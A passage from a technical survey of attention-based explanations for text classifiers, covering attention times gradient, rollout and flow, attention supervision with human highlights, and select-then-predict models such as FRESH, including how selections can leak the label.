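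These results are preliminary. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions. Dangal and Shakya ran GPT-2 with ten random seeds and OPT with five, but each Llama model with two. They also checked the rise in attention only for words five tokens back, although many of the null results are for words 40 to 90 tokens back. The rise is surprisingly small, given that adding 2.0 to a word's score before softmax multiplies its weight relative to an unchanged word by $e^2$, or about 7.4, if the scores are otherwise the same.

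Dangal and Shakya did find a benefit from inserting commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, inserting a comma lowered the probability of a target word 80 tokens away by .007, while inserting random content words lowered it by .029. They suggest that function words matter because of the information their vectors hold, not because of how much attention they receive. A new comma gives the model another vector to store information in, but extra attention to an existing comma does not change what its vector already holds. This explanation is plausible, but the random words were also inserted in different places, so position may account for part of the difference.

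Another of their arguments is less convincing. They tested whether models could recall the right one of four made-up names, and concluded that a faster decline in attention with distance does not predict worse recall. Yet the results at 80 tokens follow the order one would expect if it did. OPT had the smallest decline and the best recall (84%), the smaller Llama model came second on both (58.5%), and GPT-2 had the largest decline and the worst recall (10%). The models also differ in size and design, so three of them are not enough to establish whether the decline predicts recall.

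### Which results apply to a top-k word list

Jain and Wallace shuffled attention weights and searched for alternative ones, and found that a prediction often does not depend on one particular set of weights. This does not show that the top words are wrong. In the "waste of time" review, the encoder may have carried information about "waste" into the vector at "was". Moving the attention to "was" would then leave the prediction unchanged, even if "waste" was the reason for it in both cases. Deleting "waste" from the text would test the word itself, because the encoder would have to recompute both vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained alternatives are also evidence only about whether the weights are unique, since each model's top words could be a faithful rationale for that model.

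The correlations with gradients and with leaving words out concern words, but they cover the whole ranking and are only useful if those other scores can be trusted. Serrano and Smith's removal experiments directly test a word list only in models where each vector contains a single word, and attention did well there. In other models, the vectors with the highest weights were often not the ones that determined the label, which makes it less likely that the words at those positions are the right ones.

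Three other results apply more directly. Attention weights from an ordinary LSTM helped a classifier that processes words separately, which is a point in favor of top-k attention. Equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones on several datasets, so a ranking by attention deserves little trust on those datasets. Pruthi and colleagues' finding is a reason not to use the top-k list as proof that a model ignored a word. Dangal and Shakya's experiment applies least, because they raised attention to whole categories of words and never tested whether the most attended words in a text drove a prediction.

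## Improving the scores or training the attention

Researchers have tried to improve top-k attention in two ways. Some leave the model unchanged and compute better scores from its attention, usually by adding gradients or combining the layers. Others change how the model is trained so that the attention weights themselves yield better rationales. The first approach can explain a classifier that is already in use, while the second produces a new classifier and improves the rationales only for that one.

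### Better scores from an unchanged model

#### Attention times its gradient

The cheapest repair multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In the simple classifier, the score of word $t$ becomes

$$a_t \cdot \frac{\partial(\theta \cdot c)}{\partial a_t} = a_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

This is exactly the word's contribution to the class score. The method therefore lowers the rank of words whose vectors have little effect, and gives negative scores to words that count against the label. In the invented example with "film", "drags" and "superb", attention put "film" first, while attention times gradient puts "superb" first and "drags" last. The method needs one extra backward pass through the model.

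Serrano and Smith had tested this product by removing attention weights. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) instead deleted words from the text, which tests a rationale more directly. They measured the share of words they had to delete before the predicted label changed. With an encoder that processes each word separately, the average share was 41% when they deleted words in order of attention and 17% when they used attention times gradient. With BERT, it fell only from 59% to 52%. One would expect this smaller drop if mixing is the main problem in BERT, because the gradient corrects for how much a vector matters but not for which words supplied its contents.

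#### Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout tries to correct for mixing by tracing attention back through the layers to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, first average the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, $W$. To account for the residual connection, they give every position an extra weight on itself:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

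Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rollout multiplies the matrices of all the layers, and the classification token's row of the product contains the word scores.

Suppose a two-layer model has three positions: the classification token, "plot" and "superb". In the last layer, the classification token gives "plot" .8 of its attention and "superb" .2, so its row of the adjusted matrix is (.5, .4, .1). Multiplying this row by an invented first-layer matrix gives

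$$\begin{pmatrix} .5 & .4 & .1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} .5 & .1 & .4 \\ 0 & .55 & .45 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} .25 & .27 & .48 \end{pmatrix}$$

Last-layer attention ranks "plot" well above "superb", but rollout reverses the order because nearly half of the vector at "plot" and much of the classification token's own vector came from "superb".

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. It computes the most that could flow between the classification token and each word, given that each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, "superb" gets .4 + .4 + .1 = .9 and "plot" gets .1 + .4 = .5. Flow takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

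They tested both methods on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, the rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was .29 for raw attention, .71 for rollout and .70 for flow. The last two are barely higher than the .69 for raw attention in the first layer. For a version of DistilBERT trained on film-review sentences, the last-layer correlations with gradients were only .09, .13 and .14.

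*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and ran no benchmark in which the relevant words were known independently of the model. Its own method adds gradients and removes negative contributions at each layer, so the scores depend on the class. Rollout still has raw attention's other faults, since it ignores signs, classes, and the size and direction of the vectors. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection.

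Abnar and Zuidema warn that in decoders both methods will favor the first tokens unless users correct for how many positions can attend to each token. This bias may help explain why rollout did worse than a plain average of the layers in Jantsch and colleagues' tests.

#### Gradients and attention in decoders

Huang and Chan, whose correction to the soft tests came up earlier, designed Grad-ELLM for decoders. For each layer, it gives token $i$ the score

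$$H_i = \max\Bigl(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{i,c}\Bigr)$$

The vector $v_i$ is what the layer's attention takes from token $i$, and $w_c$ is the gradient of the predicted token's score with respect to element $c$ of the attention output. Unlike the norm-based measure, this measure accounts for the vector's direction. The weight $\lambda_i$ is a flatter substitute for the attention weight. Because softmax concentrates attention on a few tokens, Huang and Chan instead rescale its input scores to lie between 0 and 1. They then sum the results over several layers.

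Grad-ELLM is fast, taking .32 seconds per film review on Llama 3.1, compared with .31 for reading attention and 45 for a method that removes tokens one at a time. Its average score on the corrected comprehensiveness test was the best in both main models, but its lead over raw attention was large in only one (.919 against .768), where it came entirely from a dataset of yes/no questions. On the other four datasets, attention averaged .57 and Grad-ELLM .55. Huang and Chan also gave their method an advantage by testing which number of layers worked best for each model and dataset and using that number.

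Huang and Chan's ordinary deletion and insertion tests are more relevant to a top-k list because they use only the ranking. Raw last-layer attention had better average scores than standard Grad-ELLM on both tests in both models. Huang and Chan explain that Grad-ELLM spreads its scores over many words, so a little noise can change the order. Grad-ELLM may therefore work well for shading a whole text but be worse than raw attention for choosing its top 20%.

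#### Influence through generated text

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the answer may depend on an intermediate step, which in turn depends on the prompt. Attention from the answer to the prompt misses this indirect influence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score the influence of all earlier text on each part of the output, using any attribution method. They set negative scores to zero and make the scores for each part sum to 1. If the matrix $A$ holds these scores, the total influence is

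$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The first term is direct influence, the second is influence through one intermediate step, and so on. Suppose an answer draws .1 from the first sentence of the prompt, .3 from the second and .6 from a reasoning step, which itself draws .9 from the first sentence and .1 from the second. The first sentence's total influence is .1 + .6 × .9 = .64 and the second's is .3 + .6 × .1 = .36, although the second has three times as much direct influence.

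Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. They counted how many of the necessary sentences received a roughly equal share of the influence. The graph improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. But the largest gains came with methods that replace parts of the text. For scores that multiply attention by Integrated Gradients, the average over four models rose only from .36 to .39. The graph also did better in every removal test in the main results, though some differences were tiny.

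This method requires scoring every part of the output, which Walker and Ewetz kept manageable by working with whole sentences. Discarding negative scores also removes evidence against an answer. A classifier that outputs a single label has no intermediate steps, so using the graph does not change the result.

#### Learning which heads to trust

All these methods still need a way to combine the heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn a weight for each head instead of counting all heads equally. Walker and Ewetz class this work among surrogate models, which are simpler models fitted to the behavior of the original. They did not compare it with their graph. Learned weights could reduce the influence of heads that mostly attend to sinks, but they have to be learned from examples, and weights that work for news articles may not work for film reviews.

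### Training a model to have more useful attention

#### Scaling each word by a learned number

Chrysostomou and Aletras tried to reduce the effect of mixing by giving each word in the vocabulary its own number, which the model learns for the task. The number does not depend on the surrounding words. If $s_t$ is the number for the word at position $t$, the summary vector becomes

$$c = \sum_t a_t\, s_t\, h_t$$

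In the simplest version, $s_t$ is a learned weight for the word times the sum of the elements of its input vector. The table shows the share of words that had to be deleted before the label changed (lower is better), averaged over five datasets and two ways of computing attention.

| Encoder | Attention | Attention × gradient | Scaled model, attention | Scaled model, attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
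| BERT | 59% | 52% | 46% | 29% |
| LSTM | 56% | 44% | 48% | 20% |
| GRU (another recurrent network) | 57% | 43% | 45% | 16% |
| Convolutional network | 45% | 27% | 47% | 16% |
| No mixing between words | 41% | 17% | 43% | 15% |

Scaling helped most where the encoder mixes a lot of information, and mostly when the researchers also used the gradient. With plain attention, the scaled models were sometimes worse. For the better of the two kinds of attention, deleting the most attended word changed the label in 8.4% of texts without scaling and 7.3% with it. The equation suggests this is because part of a word's importance is now in $s_t$, which a ranking by $a_t$ leaves out. The gradient with respect to $a_t$ is $s_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$, so multiplying by the gradient brings $s_t$ back into the ranking. Training a scaled model and then using ordinary top-k attention loses most of the benefit.

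The effect on predictions was small. BERT's F1 score fell by about .02 on two datasets, and the other encoders improved slightly on those datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their scores beat word omission and two gradient methods in 40 of 50 comparisons, but they applied those methods to models without scaling. Those methods also usually needed fewer deletions when applied to scaled models, so part of the gain came from a model whose predictions are easier to change.

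#### Making the vectors less alike

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, started from a different fault, which is that when all the vectors in a text are nearly the same, it hardly matters which of them gets the weight. They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of all of them, which is 1 when they all point the same way. In ordinary LSTM classifiers, conicity ranged from .43 to .77, well above the level for random directions. These models also gave a lot of attention to punctuation, which made up 11% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the weight.

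The researchers added conicity to the training loss, which pushed the model to keep its vectors different while learning the task. On IMDB, conicity fell from .69 to .08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell more on questions about news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2%. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the predictions much more, and punctuation in Yelp reviews received only 3.1% of the attention.

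To check whether attention fell on the important words, they trained a separate extractor for each model to select a short set of words that preserved its predictions. On average across eight classification datasets, these words received about 70% of all attention in the new models, up from 48%, and the average relative increase was 53.5%. Without one dataset of tweets, the average relative increase is 37%. On Amazon reviews, attention to the selected words rose from 35% to 40%, but the selections grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so the attention per selected word fell.

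Keeping the vectors different ensures that the choice of position matters, but each vector can still contain information from many words. The vector at "plot", for example, could be mostly about "superb". Attention correlated more strongly with input gradients on nearly all the datasets, which suggests that the training also helped with this problem, at least in LSTMs.

#### Sparse attention

Replacing softmax with sparsemax can make attention sparse. Sparsemax chooses the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw scores. In "a truly wonderful film", softmax gave "wonderful" .76 of the weight, while sparsemax gives it all of the weight. The number of words with nonzero weight then suggests a rationale length, and readers no longer have to interpret small weights.

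However, the mixing that Meister and colleagues measured remains. In the LSTM, switching from softmax to sparsemax barely changed how evenly the words influenced each vector. On a measure with a maximum of 1, the score went from .71 to .72 on IMDB and from .93 to .91 on review sentences. A single non-zero weight could therefore still bring in information from most of the text.

Part of their case is unclear. They write that sparser attention spreads importance over more input words, but they report negative correlations, which imply the opposite because higher values of their setting mean sparser attention. They also cite Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparsity made attention more useful by another measure. But the evidence of mixing does not depend on the negative correlations, and it is enough to reject the assumption that sparse attention must be easier to interpret.

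#### Training attention on human highlights

Developers can also teach a model directly where to attend. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained an LSTM to judge what one party in a sentence feels about another, or does to it. They added a penalty for attention that differed from the words people had highlighted:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + 0.3 \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{human} \parallel \text{model})$$

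The human distribution puts equal weight on each highlighted word. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the untrained attention fell on the target of the harm, while the trained attention fell on "hurt". With trained attention, performance improved by 5 to 8 points on all four versions of the task.

Zhong and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They masked words one at a time to find the one that most affected the prediction, then checked where it ranked by attention. On the dataset about helping and harming, training improved that word's average rank from about 8 to 2 for correct predictions, and 100 highlighted examples were enough for nearly all of that improvement. On the other dataset, which covers opinions in news, the average rank was still 17 after training, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, compared with 50% expected by chance.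 Yet people judged the trained heatmaps better in 35% of comparisons and worse in only 18%, so training made attention more plausible without making it faithful. Zhong and colleagues suspect the cause was the highlights, which averaged over four words and included unnecessary ones.

### Whether the highlights cause the improvement

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested whether a gain in accuracy means that people's highlights taught the model what to look for, using a control that earlier studies had lacked. They trained some models to attend to the human highlights and others to attend to the same number of random words, chosen from outside the highlights where possible. They used BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, for sentiment, hate speech and stance detection.

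Training attention on random words often improved performance about as much as training it on human highlights. The gains were largest with only 100 or 200 training examples, which suggests that the extra task mainly stopped the models from memorizing their training data. To test this explanation, the researchers shuffled the labels so that there was no real pattern to learn. Models without the extra task soon began to overfit, while those with either kind of attention training did not.

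The training made the attention more like the highlights, but it did not do the same for explanations from SHAP, a Shapley method. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite similar results from Ferreira and colleagues (2025) with other explanation methods. SHAP might have missed subtle changes in what the models used.

Human highlights helped in one experiment. The researchers changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. When 75% of the reviews had this false clue, ordinary BERT had an F1 score of .55 on unmodified reviews. One form of attention training raised the score to .83 with human highlights, but only to .57 with random words, so the model had learned something about the reviews themselves from the highlights. But when the researchers reversed the punctuation, the F1 score was still only .01, so BERT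 still relied on the false clue wherever it was present.

The benefits also vary between tasks. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four models on 14 versions of classification tasks, with and without attention supervision. Average performance improved on six to eight tasks per model. When they resampled their three training runs, the improvement persisted on five tasks for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. The best result was for BERT on arguments about unfamiliar topics, where the F1 score rose by 14%.

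They had expected supervision to help most where the highlighted words alone were sufficient for the model's prediction, but sufficiency did not reliably predict where supervision helped. Models even tended to be more accurate on texts where the highlights were least sufficient. This may be partly an effect of the measure, which is how far the correct label's probability falls when the model sees only the highlights. That fall can be large only if the full text gave the label a high probability.

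### Why accuracy and agreement do not establish faithfulness

The punctuation experiment suggests how a supervised model can produce a convincing but wrong rationale. Suppose a review ends with "superb!" and the model has learned to give "superb" .90 of its attention, as the annotators wanted. The encoder can still carry information about the exclamation mark into the vector at "superb". Deleting "superb" might lower the probability of a positive label from .95 to .90, while changing the exclamation mark to a question mark lowers it to .10. The prediction depends on the exclamation mark, even though the rationale matches the human highlight and the model is accurate on reviews with the same punctuation habits.

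Agreement with highlights is especially weak evidence after this kind of training, because the training rewarded the model for that agreement. It shows that the model learned where to put its attention, but the random-word control shows that a model can learn this even for words with no special connection to the label. Higher accuracy is no better as evidence, because the extra task can raise it by preventing overfitting. After any of these forms of training, a developer still has to test the new model's rationales against a size-matched random baseline.

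## Giving a second classifier only the selected words

The repairs described so far try to make attention a better guide to what a model used. With FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency Thresholding), Jain and colleagues get around that requirement. They let attention choose the words, reliably or not, and then train another classifier that receives only those words. FRESH has three parts:

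1. A scoring model, which is an ordinary BERT classifier, learns the task from full texts. FRESH ignores its labels and uses only its importance scores for the words. These can come from attention, gradients, LIME or any other attribution method.
2. An extractor cuts each text down to its rationale. The top-k rule is enough for this, although a trained model can also do it.
3. A second classifier, also built on BERT, learns to predict the original labels from the rationales alone.

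In the running example, the second classifier would train on thousands of pairs, including "drags superb" with the label "positive". From the other pairs it might learn that "superb" usually outweighs "drags". Fragments are familiar to this classifier because it trains on them, so the main objection to removal tests does not apply. Labeling a new text requires running both models.

Jain and colleagues also trained an extractor to imitate the top-k selections, but this did not improve the results. Adding human highlights to that training helped slightly on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC.

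### Training the selector and the classifier together

Lei and colleagues had trained both parts of their select-then-predict model at once. Their selector gives each word a probability and draws a random selection $z$, where $z_t$ is 1 if it keeps word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The classifier then makes a prediction $\hat{y}(z)$ from the kept words, at a cost of

$$\text{cost}(z) = \lVert \hat{y}(z) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

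The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes long rationales and the $\lambda_2$ term penalizes scattered words. Keeping a word is all-or-nothing, so an ordinary gradient cannot pass through the choice to the selector's parameters $\theta$. Lei and colleagues instead sample a few selections and average

$$\text{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}$$

Training with this estimate makes selections with low loss more likely relative to those with high loss. But a 30-word text has about a billion possible selections, so a few samples give a noisy estimate.

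When Jain and colleagues ran this joint model on SST with five random seeds, its F1 ranged from .47 to .84, while FRESH with attention stayed between .80 and .82. The joint model also tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they had to impose the rationale length at test time. It also needed an extensive search for good penalty settings, repeated for each rationale length.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes another problem with joint training. Suppose a review has one informative sentence and one vague sentence, and the selector starts by choosing the vague one. The classifier learns to use only that sentence and does badly when it receives the other, so switching would raise the selector's loss, and the selector keeps choosing the vague sentence. The paper proves that the loss is concave in the selection probabilities, which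 allows training to settle on a poor selection. With soft attention, the classifier receives some of every sentence, and under certain conditions the loss is convex.

The paper's remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), combines the two. A selector computes one set of attention weights. One classifier receives the whole text, weighted by attention, and a second receives only the $q$% of words or sentences with the highest weights. Training reduces the errors of both classifiers and the difference between their predictions. After training, A2R uses only the second classifier. It is therefore a version of top-k attention in which the weights are trained for use with the selection step.

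To provoke the problem, the researchers first trained the classifier on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then trained the whole system to predict aroma. In the hardest version, an ordinary joint model selected the opening sentence in 80.5% of reviews, compared with 41.5% for A2R. The ordinary model still got 76.8% of the labels right, probably because beers that look good often smell good too. A select-then-predict model can therefore be fairly accurate while selecting the wrong sentence. Even A2R selected the opening sentence 97% of the time when the target was palate.

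On whole film reviews, A2R's selections matched human highlights with an F1 of .35, compared with .24 for the ordinary joint model. This is a gain in plausibility, but the paper does not test whether the selection reflects how the selector reached its choice.

### How well the second classifier does

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. All selections consist of separate words. The last column shows the range over random seeds in brackets.

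| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | .90 | .81 | .68 | .74 (.47–.84) |
| AG News | 20% | .94 | .91 | .86 | .92 (.90–.92) |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | .73 | .66 | .62 | .47 (.38–.53) |
| Movies | 30% | .95 | .94 | .93 | .87 (.80–.91) |
| MultiRC | 20% | .68 | .63 | .66 | .64 (.61–.65) |

When attention selects the words, the second classifier loses only .01 on Movies but .09 on SST, where it receives about three words per sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) express such losses as increases in error in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, reporting that FRESH makes 90% more errors than a full-text classifier on SST and 50% more on AG News.

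The Movies result is less impressive than it looks, because even a random 30% of a long review will usually contain some opinion. Jain and colleagues did not include a classifier trained on random words in this comparison, so it does not show how much attention contributed. The gradient column partly fills this gap. On SST, words chosen by attention gave a score .13 higher than the same number chosen by gradients, so attention was clearly better at finding useful words there, but gradients were better on MultiRC.

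In the user study, readers judged 69% of MultiRC answers correctly from FRESH passages and 65% from random passages, a difference of four texts out of 100. They judged 87% correctly from human rationales. With separate words instead of passages, they judged 65% correctly for FRESH and 58% for random selection. FRESH had a larger advantage over random selection on the film reviews discussed earlier, especially for separate words. Jain and colleagues used the best version of FRESH for each dataset, so these are not all results for attention.

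### What FRESH guarantees

Once the extractor has chosen the words, the second classifier's label depends only on those words. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this property "certification of exclusion". Ordinary top-k attention lacks it because the classifier it explains has processed every word.

The guarantee applies only to the second classifier, not to the whole system. An unselected word can still change the final label, because deleting it can change the attention scores and therefore the selection. Deleting "but" from the running example might raise the score of "moving" above that of "drags", and the second classifier would then receive "superb moving".

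Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell why FRESH selected a particular rationale, and unclear how the second classifier uses it. Given "drags superb", the classifier might rely entirely on "superb". Checking this requires applying another attribution method or a removal test to the rationale itself.

The rationale also does not show for certain which words the scoring model used, because that model had the full text and may have relied on other words. The two models sometimes give different labels. If the SST scores are close to accuracies, a full-text classifier at .90 and a second classifier at .81 must disagree on at least 9% of the sentences. FRESH replaces a classifier that is already in use with another one, so it cannot explain the original.

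### How the selection can give away the label

In select-then-predict training, the selector reads the whole text and can pass on its own decision through its choice of words. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) therefore claims too much when it describes this training as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

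Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. A selector classifies the full text, then passes on the first word if the result is positive or the first two if it is negative. The second classifier only has to count the words. For the running example, it would receive "The" and predict "positive". The system is as accurate as the hidden full-text classifier, and the guarantee still holds, but the rationale explains nothing.

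A reader would notice that trick. A less obvious selector could pass on the three most positive words whenever it predicted "positive", and the three most negative words otherwise. The rationales would look sensible even though the selector had made the real decision from the full text.

Jacovi and Goldberg show why this matters with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It predicts "negative" based on that word but gives the second classifier "disappointed", because its training rewarded choosing words that people would highlight. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label, even though "Iran" is not in the rationale.

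They also tested whether selections carry such signals by training a network to predict a model's decision from the pattern of selected positions, without the words. The network scored 69% on IMDB for Lei and colleagues' joint model and 54% for FRESH, where chance is 50%. On AG News it scored 41% and 35%, where chance is 25%. Counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and selected words also predicted FRESH's decisions slightly better when taken from the rationale than from the full text (43.3% against 41.4% on AG News).

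Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results do not prove that the classifiers used the signals. The pattern of positions also reveals the length of the text, which may be related to the label. And a classifier that receives the selected words joined together has no information about where the gaps were. But FRESH seems to leak less than joint training, as expected, because its training does not reward the scoring model for helping the second classifier.

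#### Attempts to prevent leakage

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found an extreme case in which a joint model selected only a period as its reason for a positive rating of a beer's appearance. To study the cause, they trained a selector to keep about 10% of each text, with no reward for accuracy. A classifier trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, whereas a classifier trained on full texts got only about 58% right from the same selections. They conclude that the first classifier had learned meaningless patterns in the selections. It may also have memorized its training examples, since it did much worse on new texts. The full-text classifier may have scored lower partly because it was unfamiliar with fragments.

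Liu and colleagues' remedy adds an attacker that searches each text for words that make the classifier predict the wrong label. The classifier then learns to treat those words as uninformative. With 10% of the text selected, this raised agreement (F1) with human highlights on beer appearance from .49 to .58. They used a single random seed for the text experiments, but agreement improved at all three rationale lengths and for all three aspects of the beer reviews.

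A selector can also pass information to the classifier by leaving something out. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) give the example of ice cream that sells only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector could hide the temperature on every colder day by setting it to zero, and the classifier could learn that zero means no sales. The predictions would be perfect, but the explanation for a colder day would leave out temperature. Their method replaces hidden values with random draws from the data, which makes a hidden value hard to recognize. They tested it mostly on data other than text.

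Ellinson and colleagues also describe an earlier remedy by Jethani and colleagues (2021), who train the classifier on randomly cut inputs before training the selector. FRESH trains them in the opposite order, so its classifier learns from the selections themselves and can still pick up any accidental link between selection and label. Training on random cuts would prevent that, but it would not stop a selector from basing its decision on "Iran" and then passing the classifier "disappointed", which is itself a negative word.

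*MIL-BERT* (2026) reports performance guarantees for idempotent selectors, which return the same selection when run on their own output. The complete system, including the selector, must then give a rationale the same label as the full text. This would rule out the word-counting trick unless the first one or two words were enough for the selector to choose the label. A fixed 20% cut is not idempotent, since a second pass would cut the rationale again.

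#### Whether people can understand the selector

Zheng and colleagues argue that a rationale is an explanation only if people understand how the selector chose it. They replaced single words in review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice", and kept only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The selection still changed in 34% of cases for one jointly trained model and 23% for another. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.

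Graduate students with machine learning knowledge then saw ten of the model's selections and tried to tell whether further selections came from the original or altered sentence. They got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. The experiment did not include FRESH, so selections based on attention may be more stable or less stable than these.

### Texts from new domains

A second classifier may rely on patterns in how the words were selected that do not carry over to other kinds of text. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained FRESH on one dataset and tested it on others without retraining. The table shows the macro F1 scores for sentiment classification.

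| Trained on | Tested on | Full text | Attention | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | .90 | .81 | .88 |
| SST | IMDB | .84 | .53 | .82 |
| SST | Yelp | .88 | .73 | .88 |
| IMDB | IMDB | .91 | .80 | .88 |
| IMDB | SST | .86 | .72 | .81 |
| Yelp | Yelp | .97 | .90 | .94 |
| Yelp | SST | .87 | .70 | .59 |
| Yelp | IMDB | .89 | .65 | .78 |

When the data changed from review sentences to whole reviews, the full-text classifier's score fell by .06, while the score of FRESH with plain attention fell by .28, to barely above chance. Multiplying attention by its gradient prevented most of that loss, but it did worse than plain attention when the data changed from Yelp to SST. The amount of text selected may explain part of the change, because the researchers kept 20% of the text on SST, 10% on Yelp and 2% on IMDB.

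Chrysostomou and Aletras also expected scoring methods with better comprehensiveness and sufficiency to give better second classifiers, but found no consistent relationship. Each correlation covered only five methods, so they could have detected only a very strong one. Still, on reviews of musical instruments, attention had a comprehensiveness of .26, the same as random words, and gradients multiplied by the input had .28, yet the second classifier scored .62 with the words chosen by attention and .46 with those chosen by the gradient method. Words can be useful for training a new classifier even if the original classifier didn't rely on them.

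### Keeping the full text

Two alternatives let the classifier read the full text, so they can't guarantee that the unselected words had no effect on the label. Jacovi and Goldberg propose predicting the label first, then selecting words, and then checking that the same classifier gives those words alone the same label. They also train the classifier on randomly cut texts so that it can handle fragments. The selection cannot lower accuracy, because the label comes from the full text. But the check is lenient. With the probabilities invented earlier, it would accept "drags, superb" because the two words alone have a .70 probability of being positive, even though "drags" counts against that label.

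Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, train a classifier and an extractor together to minimize

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_f L_{\text{faith}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

The faithfulness term $L_{\text{faith}}$, weighted by $\alpha_f$, rewards comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while $L_{\text{plaus}}$, weighted by $\alpha_p$, rewards agreement with human highlights. The extractor scores every word, and the top-k rule selects the k highest-scoring ones. On a combined measure of faithfulness, plausibility and task performance, the best version beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9% over five datasets.

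Some of that gain is expected, because the training rewards high scores on the same measures that the researchers report. The training also makes the classifier's predictions depend more on whatever words the extractor selects.
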